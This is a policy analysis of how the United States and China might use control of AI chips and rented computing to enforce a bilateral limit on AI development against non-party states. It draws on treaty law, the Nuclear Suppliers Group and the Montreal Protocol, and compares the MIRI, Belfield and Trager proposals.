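# Using control of AI chips and cloud computing to extend a US–China AI deal to other countries

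## What a US–China deal would leave uncovered

Most developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and people who worry about those systems often propose that the two governments agree on limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on building systems with some dangerous ability. Such a two-party deal would bind only those two countries. Any other state (a "third country" or "non-party" to international lawyers) could carry on with the work that the two had given up.

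One proposal is for the United States and China to hold countries outside the deal to its limits by attaching conditions to chips, chip factories and rented computing power. This might work because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Nobody has tried it, and as of December 2026 there is no US–China deal to enforce. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from US controls aimed at China itself, from proposals, and from older regimes that rationed other goods.

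### How developers make an advanced model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a stretch of text. They then measure the error and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over trillions of words. This process, called training, requires the hardware to do an enormous number of multiplications and additions.

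Engineers measure the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is the total number it uses. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) An ordinary processor handles relatively few operations at a time, while an accelerator, or AI chip, handles many thousands in parallel. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. In a large run, developers get perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

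A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier models applies, would take a single H100 nearly 8,000 years. About 32,000 H100s could finish it in 90 days. At a rough price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost close to $1 billion, and with their servers and cooling they would draw something like 45 megawatts. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but a run of this size still requires a data centre with its own heavy power supply, cooling, and a network fast enough to make thousands of accelerators work as one machine. A developer that does not own a data centre can rent time in somebody else's, even from another continent, which the industry calls remote access.

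After the big training run, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more specialised material so that it follows instructions, say, or writes good code. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original computing. The leading laboratories also run long phases of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. These phases can take much more computing than fine-tuning. Answering users takes computing too, but one copy of a large model can run on one or a few servers, and only a service with millions of customers needs a data centre.

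Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall a published copy. Someone who downloads the weights skips the expensive training and needs only enough hardware to fine-tune and run the model.

Export controls already give governments one way to decide who gets accelerators. These laws require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, and since October 2022 it has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. This makes any joint scheme awkward, because the two governments would have to use together a tool that Washington currently uses against Beijing.

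### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

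At a summit in Washington in September, the two countries made that intention more specific. Citing a White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, though elsewhere it means a system far beyond human ability.) Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

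Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release comes closest to covering development, but the two governments can compare testing methods without promising to hold back a model that fails. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, pointed out in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that Bessent's prepared remarks left unclear whether the incident channel was already working.

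Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account includes no limit on AI development and does not mention chips. The plan for an incident channel had, if anything, become vaguer since September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore one, with its scope and operation still unclear.

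American officials claimed more once they were home. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to a public radio report, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work,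 according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development. They have agreed to talk and, at least in principle, to warn each other of serious incidents. If Bessent's account is right, they have also agreed to keep a person involved in major military operations, but that rule covers only how AI is used, so a country could follow it fully while training any model it liked. The "joint guardrails" might one day include a limit on development, but for now they are only a phrase from a press briefing. The wider relationship isn't clearly moving toward a limit either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened its chip rules against Chinese companies, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

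### Why the outsiders matter

Suppose the two governments did reach a real limit, and kept to it. How much would the rest of the world matter?

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *D* be the number of months of further work that separate the two parties from some dangerous capability on the day they stop. Let *L* be the number of months by which the best outsider trails them, and *r* the outsider's pace after that day, as a multiple of the pace the two parties used to keep. Without a deal, the capability arrives after *D* months. With a deal that the parties honour and the outsider ignores, it arrives after (*L* + *D*)/*r* months. The deal has therefore bought a delay of

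(*L* + *D*)/*r* − *D*.

If the outsider moves at the parties' old pace (*r* = 1), the delay is exactly *L*, the outsider's lag, however far away the danger was at the start. With invented figures of 18 months for *L* and 12 for *D*, the capability arrives after 30 months instead of 12, a delay of 18. The delay grows to 48 months if the outsider moves at half the old pace, and shrinks to 8 months if it moves at 1.5 times the old pace.

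It is hard to predict whether *r* would rise or fall. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and build on their open-weight models, so a halt by the leaders could slow everyone behind them. But researchers and investors who could no longer do this work in California or Beijing might take it elsewhere, which would speed up the outsider. The lag is almost as uncertain, though proposals for AI agreements do estimate it. Even for the US lead over China, which both governments presumably study closely, Trump gave several figures in a single answer quoted by CBS News: at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and "some people say two years."

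A delay of a year or two might still be worthwhile if people used the time to make the capability less dangerous. But countries outside the deal also affect whether the parties sign it and whether they stay in it. When Trump refused in September to slow down, his stated reason was that the United States was ahead and meant to remain so. A government with that aim will not want to pause while a third country catches up. Each party would also have to wonder whether the other was secretly continuing its work through a friendly country.

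The most obvious way to cover other countries is to invite them to join the deal. Brookings lists expansion to wider international cooperation among the issues the two governments still need to address, along with open-source models and the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls. But President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Even under a president who favored treaties, some states would join late or never. Any plan for these holdouts has to deal with at least three kinds of outsider, which need different amounts of computing and get it in different ways.

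#### A state with its own programme

Some governments want their own advanced models for prestige, for security or to avoid depending on American and Chinese companies. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi has published a series of open-weight models called Falcon since 2023. To train at the frontier, such a state needs tens of thousands of accelerators and the electricity to run them. By the figures above, a single large run uses about a billion dollars' worth of chips. Purchases that large are hard to hide, and a supplier can do real harm to the programme by refusing to sell. But a state also has more means to retaliate than any other outsider, since it has a treasury, allies, laws and perhaps minerals or energy that the US and China want.

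#### A state that hosts data centres for others

A country may host data centers without wanting to train AI models itself. It offers land, power and favorable taxes, foreign companies fill the data centers with AI chips, and customers rent the computing from anywhere. The chips arrive lawfully and stay in the country, and after that only data crosses the border.

The US government is already worried about this route. Its rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the destinations for which the rule requires licences. A two-party deal would widen the problem, because American companies would have the same reason as Chinese ones to rent computing abroad. Developers from both countries could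 then do in a host country what they could no longer do at home. The host's government might not know, because a data-centre operator can see how much computing a customer uses much more easily than what the customer is doing with it.

At the briefing on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad at all, KJZZ reported. It is unclear how seriously to take this, because the rule from four days earlier exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A ban would leave less American-owned computing abroad for anyone to misuse, but also less for Washington to attach conditions to.

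#### A private group inside a non-party

Finally, the deal would not cover companies, university laboratories or criminal organisations in countries that have neither joined it nor passed a similar law. Work that would be illegal in the United States and China may be legal there. The governments of these countries have not promised to look for such work and may lack the staff to find it.

A well-funded company of this kind is much like a small state programme and depends on the same purchases or rented data centres. But a poorer group can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a few dozen chips or fewer, and an order that size looks like one from any engineering firm or hospital. Refusing to sell it 30,000 accelerators would not stop such a group, because it doesn't need them.

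One country can contain all of these, with a national programme, foreign-owned data centres and a start-up that rents space in one of them. The two parties could not write a single condition that fitted every case. But every case requires hardware that other people make, and hardware, unlike research papers and downloaded weights, is expensive, countable and has to come from a supplier. Can control of the computing supply close the gap that a two-party deal would leave?

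## What it means to bind a country that has not agreed

The United States and China could write a worldwide limit into their deal, but it would not legally bind other countries. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. According to a legal commentary, *Article 34*, this rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states, though it is not absolute. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

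Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates a duty for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Rights require less, since Article 36 presumes that a state assents to a right until it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must then meet the conditions attached to it. In principle, a two-party deal could offer every country a right to buy accelerators on stated conditions, and a country that bought none would owe nothing. Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to bind other states if it becomes customary law, but a limit that only two countries observe is far from being custom.

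If the United States and China used a chip export ban to pressure a country into signing a treaty, its signature would probably still be valid. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state concluded because of a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, but refusing to sell chips does not usually count as force. When governments negotiated the convention, a group of mostly developing countries tried to add economic pressure to this article, but got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

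### Duties, conditions, rewards and threats

"Binding" a country outside the deal can mean different things. Suppose the deal caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and such a country wants to buy 50,000 accelerators for a national data centre.

The country's government might accept the cap in writing. The cap would then be a legal obligation, and a training run above it would be a breach even on chips made in that country.

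Or the sellers might make supply conditional, delivering the chips only if the buyer promises not to use them for a training run above the cap and lets someone check. The buyer can refuse and go without the chips, and the promise covers only what the sellers wrote into it. The two powers can impose these terms through their own export laws, which bind the exporter, so the third country's government does not have to agree to anything.

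An inducement is a reward for going further. The US and China might offer a larger quota of chips, or faster licences, to a country that applies the cap to everyone on its territory. Coercion is a threat to make a country worse off than before, for instance by cutting off repairs and software for data centres it already runs.

The line between a condition and a threat depends on what the country could previously expect. A refusal to sell AI chips to a country that has never bought them leaves it no worse off than before. But if the country bought them freely last year and has built power stations for the next delivery, the same refusal takes away a supply it had planned on, and its government will call this coercion with some justification.

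A chokepoint is a stage of supply with few suppliers and no close substitute. Whoever controls one can set conditions on what passes through it. Their rewards and threats are also more credible, because they have something valuable to promise or withhold. This control can't create a legal obligation, but it may give a country more to lose by refusing one.

From here on, the United States and China "bind" a third country if that country, and the people working in it, stay within the deal's limits because of the terms on which the two supply or withhold computing. A country that never meant to train a large model is not bound in this sense, because it would have complied anyway. Binding comes in degrees, since a country might keep to one limit and ignore another, or comply for five years and then stop.

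### Nuclear suppliers in the 1970s

The closest precedent for two rivals setting terms for other countries comes from the nuclear trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. All parties promised to export nuclear material and equipment to such states only under safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A committee of exporters under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of the goods this covered, so called because exporting anything on it triggered safeguards. The members accepted the terms by exchanging notes, and most then sent identical letters to the IAEA (United Nations, 2000). A buyer could not resell the goods to a non-nuclear state outside the treaty unless that state also accepted safeguards on them.

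In May 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device. Canada had sold it the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* traces the group's origin to the test, because it demonstrated that countries could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes.

Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* show that the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, chose to form the group through a small, quiet meeting of the main nuclear exporters rather than a large public conference, and to approach Moscow and Paris first. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but his advisers assumed it should be included from the outset, and by December 1974 it had agreed to attend.

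France was much harder to persuade. It had refused to sign the NPT and feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But the group needed France, because it could sell on looser conditions than everybody else, and because the West Germans would take part only if all the key suppliers did. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. All the participants understood that this meant settling for the conditions that the least willing member would accept.

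The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. Each government undertook to apply the same policies through its own export decisions rather than through a treaty. Suppliers would require physical security, deliver listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and ask the buyer's government for an assurance that it would not make nuclear explosives. They would also show restraint over the most sensitive technology, such as plants for enriching uranium, and consult one another about difficult cases. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) records that the United States and the Soviet Union sent similar letters about these exports, both dated 11 January 1978. A buyer outside the NPT still had no duty under that treaty, but it met much the same terms from every important seller.

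#### Conditions on the goods or on the country

The nuclear suppliers' most bitter argument would come up again with AI chips. Canada wanted suppliers to require buyers to put *all* their nuclear facilities under safeguards, wherever the facilities came from. France would accept safeguards only on what the contract covered. French officials considered the broader demand "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had declined them.

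They were right about that, but the narrow version has a serious loophole. A country that already owns 20,000 unrestricted H100s could buy 20,000 more by promising not to use them in a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, then move its ordinary work onto the new chips and train on the old ones. By the figures given earlier (32,000 chips for 90 days), the forbidden run would take 144 days, and the country would have kept its promise about every chip it was sold. To close the loophole, the sellers would have to set a condition for the whole country, which is much like asking it to join the deal.

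In 1975 the French view prevailed. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next, including about broad safeguards. It adopted those safeguards only after the Gulf War had exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme, and years later it made an exception for India. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the group now has 48 member states, including China, and participation is still voluntary.

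The original guidelines had other weaknesses. George Vest, the American official who negotiated them, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. They also left out dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and nuclear uses. In 1978–79, British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was trying to buy inverters, ordinary industrial power supplies that an enrichment plant also needs. Like inverters, AI accelerators are inherently dual-use.

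#### Why the superpowers cooperated

To explain why two enemies would cooperate in this way, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in return for benefits, and a cartel that the powerful imposed. Political scientists had mostly described it as one or the other. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the superpowers must coerce some states into compliance, which is practical only if most of the others comply willingly.

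Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower would commit up to 100 units of resources to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that coercing one determined state takes 20. One superpower alone could coerce five states, and the two together could coerce ten. If thirty states want the bomb, enforcement fails either way. If a bargain satisfies 24 of them, the two superpowers can together coerce the remaining six, which neither would do alone.

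The superpowers acted together partly to share the burden and partly because, if Washington alone pressured a would-be nuclear state, Moscow could win a grateful ally by helping it. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular states. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its own clients have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that they changed their minds after seeing how unruly newly armed allies became. They tested their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

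Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, gathered responses from four scholars. Julia Macdonald found the argument convincing but asked whether rising powers such as China would want to collude as the Soviet Union had. Answering that requires evidence about China in particular. The historian Leopoldo Nuti was more doubtful. He thought the superpowers had reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. He noted that the Soviet Union did not criticise India's test in 1974. By then West Germany had accepted the NPT, and a nuclear-armed India might be useful against China. Washington tolerated the nuclear ambitions of Israel and Pakistan when it had more urgent business with them.

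Nuti agrees that the two colluded and mainly disputes the explanation. But his objection makes the collusion look less dependable. The Soviet government kept quiet about India's test, then agreed within months to meet with the other suppliers. Enforcement of an AI deal would probably be just as uneven, strict towards countries that worried both powers and lax towards a useful friend of either.

The bargain also depended on security. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that each superpower protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without the bomb if they trusted that protection. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, stressed a related part of Coe and Vaynman's argument, that a state is more willing to restrain itself if it expects the great powers to restrain its rivals too. In AI, too, a government that would never accept a cap alone might accept one if it were confident that its neighbours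 faced the same terms.

Other parts of the precedent apply poorly to AI. By 1975 most of the states that the suppliers dealt with had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, and an international inspectorate was in place to check. A two-party AI deal would start without similar promises from other countries or a body to verify them. Many governments regard a large national model as an industrial achievement, so a large number of them could need to be coerced. Inspection would also be harder, because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but they can't tell what a data centre has been computing by counting its chips.

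The rivalry is less new. Throughout this period the United States and its allies also restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, through a committee called CoCom, while cooperating with Moscow on nuclear exports. But the Soviet Union had its own reactors and fuel, whereas China is itself a target of the chip controls.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade clause

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A factory could escape the limits by moving to a country that had not joined, so the negotiators also had to consider those countries. *Article 4*, available from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), places duties only on the parties and sets rules for their trade with countries outside the protocol.

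Parties had to ban imports of the first group of listed chemicals from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Later amendments added more chemicals. Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making and using these chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports to non-parties of equipment that would help produce them. The article also provides for import bans on products that contain the chemicals, and it required parties to study a ban on products made with them but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFCs.

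In the original 1987 text, which UNEP also publishes, the ban on exports to non-parties applied only to parties operating under Article 5, the provision for developing countries. The amended ban applies to every party.

Two further clauses would be worth copying. Paragraph 8 lets parties trade normally with a country that has not joined, if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the limits and it has submitted data to show this. A government that will not sign for domestic reasons can therefore still avoid the penalty by complying. Paragraph 9 defines non-parties separately for each substance, so a country that accepted the original limits but not a later one counts as a non-party only for the substance added later. An AI deal could likewise treat a country as a non-party only for the limits it has not accepted.

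Non-parties came under more pressure as more countries joined the protocol. They could still make CFCs, but each country that joined was one fewer they could sell to or buy from. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had joined, so the parties controlled most of the market before the bans began.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. It is hard to say how much Article 4's penalty for staying out contributed, because the protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost, while chemical companies developed acceptable substitutes for the chemicals being phased out.

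Accelerators differ from CFCs in ways that mostly make it harder to bind non-parties. CFCs leak away or get used up, so a country without its own factory has to keep buying them, whereas a chip goes on computing for years after the sale. (Rented computing is closer to CFCs in this respect, since the owner can end the service.) CFCs also did the damage themselves, but an accelerator can serve a hospital as easily as a forbidden training run, so a ban on trade with all non-parties would stop far more harmless work than harmful. The protocol's members were also giving up CFCs themselves, while the two parties to an AI deal would presumably keep their chips and existing models and ask others to stay behind. Other governments are likely to resent that.

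Import restrictions may be the more useful lesson. The United States and China are enormous markets, and they could refuse to import AI services built on a model trained above the limit. That would matter to a company hoping to sell abroad, though not to a military programme.

### The argument in six premises

The case for extending a US–China deal through computing has six premises.

1. *Control.* The two countries between them control an input to advanced AI.
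2. *Reach.* Their laws can set terms for that input beyond their own borders.
3. *Joint will.* Both would use this power to enforce the shared limit.
4. *No escape.* Outsiders cannot get enough of the input some other way.
5. *Need.* The activity that the deal limits requires a lot of the input.
6. *Durability.* Using the lever does not destroy it.

If all six premises are true, the United States and China can enforce the limit on third countries for as long as both comply with it themselves. The premises can fail in different ways, and in some cases much of the conclusion would still be true.

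If the US and China do not control the input, they have nothing to attach a condition to. They would have to recruit whoever holds it, as Kissinger had to recruit France, and the deal would no longer be between two parties. If they have control but no reach, they can still refuse exports from their own territory, but they cannot set terms for a chip that a foreign factory makes and sells to a foreign buyer.

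If the US and China lack the will to act together, one of them may still restrict supply for its own purposes. But the other can then sell to the countries its rival turns away, so third countries can choose between patrons instead of facing the single set of terms that the argument depends on. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing competition among the great powers is already eroding the nuclear regime that their cooperation once supported.

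When outsiders can get around the controls, the United States and China can no longer prevent the activity their deal limits, but they may still slow it. In the earlier example, the leaders were 12 months from the danger and the best outsider trailed them by 18 months. If smuggling and home-made chips let that outsider advance at a quarter of its old pace, it would reach the danger in 120 months, so the deal would still delay the danger by 108 months. Leaky controls can therefore be well worth having. They may also become leakier over time. Gheorghe (2019) argued in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel to regulate nuclear transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder.

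Whether a country would need the controlled chips or cloud computing to break the deal depends on what the deal forbids. It would need them for an enormous training run, but not to fine-tune an open-weight model for some dangerous purpose. If the deal bans such fine-tuning, the argument fails even if its other five premises are true. If durability is the weak premise, the United States and China can bind other countries today but can't count on doing so for the life of the deal. Each refusal to supply chips or computing gives the countries it affects, and any company that hopes to sell to them, a reason to build a supply that neither power controls.

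The argument is fragile because it needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. But the premises affect one another. China makes its own accelerators and is an obvious alternative supplier for a country that Washington has refused, so if China were also willing to enforce the deal, that country would lose one of its main ways around the controls. Enforcement also makes the durability premise less likely to hold, since the more often and more harshly the United States and China use their control, the sooner they are likely to lose it.

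## Proposals that would enforce AI limits through chip supply

The most detailed plan for using chip supply against countries outside an AI deal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards such AI until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

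They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up and undermine the deal, "likely in a couple of years". In the earlier formula, the outsider's lag, *L*, would therefore be about 24 months. The estimate is only a rough guess because its one cited source is a benchmarking company's comparison of countries.

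### A limit that a few hundred chips could break

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Governments can't recall open-weight models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

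These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and California's law applies only above 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computing every year.

But a low limit is harder to enforce. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 320 H100s, worth about $10 million, compared with 32,000 at California's threshold.

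This is why the draft also requires any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that the coalition monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend, and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even on optimistic assumptions about their speed. Member governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster on their territory. The coalition would also track each new AI chip from the factory to its registered data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

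At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council acts only when both agree, and either country can veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates monitoring. Other countries can recommend amendments, but only the council can adopt them. A country that joined to get chips would therefore accept rules that Washington and Beijing could later change without its consent.

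### What a country outside the MIRI agreement would face

Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties without authorisation, and the draft sets a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse unless there was a strong case for an exception. The coalition would also have to authorise and track sales to non-parties of other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. Mass production at 28 nanometres began around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in most modern phones and laptops, and applying it harshly would restrict far more than AI.

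The draft would still let a company in a country outside the agreement rent chips inside a member state, because the coalition would already be monitoring those chips. The commentary mentions banning such rentals, or even access to finished models, as a further step if members needed one. The draft also forbids members to assist prohibited research elsewhere. This is meant to cover, for example, a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

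The bigger gap is the chips that non-parties already own. Article I of the draft allows only members to own potentially dangerous chip clusters, but a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't consented. The coalition would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 320 chips needed for a forbidden run fall between the last two figures, where detection is doubtful. Inside a member state, police and tax records could help with the search, but in a non-party the coalition would have to rely mainly on sales records and spying.

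If members found "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, the draft would have them first impose trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could decide on its own to sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The council would review the action afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have agreed to this. The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence, which would be controversial because many governments reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent.

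The threat could also damage the agreement, because an unlawful threat of force, unlike a refusal to sell chips, can void a country's signature on a treaty. The more the coalition relied on threatening air strikes to bring countries in, the weaker those countries' legal commitment would be.

In this plan, denying chips gives other countries an early reason to join and slows those that refuse, but stopping a determined refuser would ultimately take force. Scher and colleagues need force because they aim for complete prevention. They point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They consider even one such exception intolerable for superintelligence. Still, they accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and imperfect supply controls might achieve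 such a pause.

A country might also join, collect chips and then leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit this is difficult in practice, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Members worried about this could build chips with switches that let others turn the chips off.

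### Withholding only the best chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, a milder design with a different group of countries in charge. Countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow certain safeguards. A new International AI Agency would write the safeguards and monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. If sellers refused a state these chips, they would reconsider once it complied.

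The safeguards would be based on national rules for training runs above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, such as requirements to notify the government in advance, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let independent experts test it. A country could still carry out large training runs and develop advanced AI under supervision, but it would lose its chip supply if it became what Belfield calls a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

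Belfield would build up to this in four phases. Sellers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Next they would keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, backed by random audits, and then add security features to the chips, such as a location check. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase. The first three phases would also strengthen existing US export controls, so governments could begin them before deciding on the fourth.

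The design covers much less trade than MIRI's. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall. A country that lost access to them could still buy phones, cars and ordinary servers.

He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because the US and China are too hostile, Beijing objects to the chip controls, and Washington and its allies fear Chinese espionage. China could in principle regain access to chips by meeting the safeguards, an option the present controls do not offer. But the design assumes China is excluded, so a US–China deal that borrowed it would have to add China as a partner.

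A cap on training would also undermine Belfield's argument that countries can't usefully stockpile advanced chips because a newer generation makes them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That argument holds only while the frontier keeps moving, which the cap would stop, and the MIRI draft even bans research into better AI chips. A stockpiled H100 would then remain just as useful for a forbidden training run until it wore out. A two-party cap would therefore make stockpiles more valuable, and governments that expected one would have good reason to buy early.

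### Certifying a country's rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI meets international standards. It would not inspect individual companies or projects. One model for it is the Financial Action Task Force, which does something similar for laws against money laundering. Foreign banks can become wary of doing business in a country that the Task Force lists as deficient.

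Countries could enforce the standards by refusing to export specialised AI hardware to uncertified countries and by banning imports of goods if anyone in an uncertified country had used AI in making them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. Each newly certified country would then have to restrict trade with uncertified countries, so those countries would lose more trade as membership grew, as happened under the Montreal Protocol.

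The import ban could affect even a country that made all its own chips, if it wanted to sell abroad. But customs officers would struggle to apply it. A factory might have used an AI system to write its software or plan its deliveries, and the finished goods would not show it. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a simpler version of this problem with circuit boards washed in CFCs. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on those countries.

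| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Chip-exporting states, using an international agency's findings | An international organisation certifies, and states apply the trade rules |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips, chipmaking tools and unrestricted purchase of other modern chips | Large quantities of the best AI chips | AI hardware and buyers for goods made with AI |
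| How they get it back | Join, register their clusters, accept monitoring and restrict research | Comply with the agency's safeguards | Raise national regulation to the standard and obtain certification |
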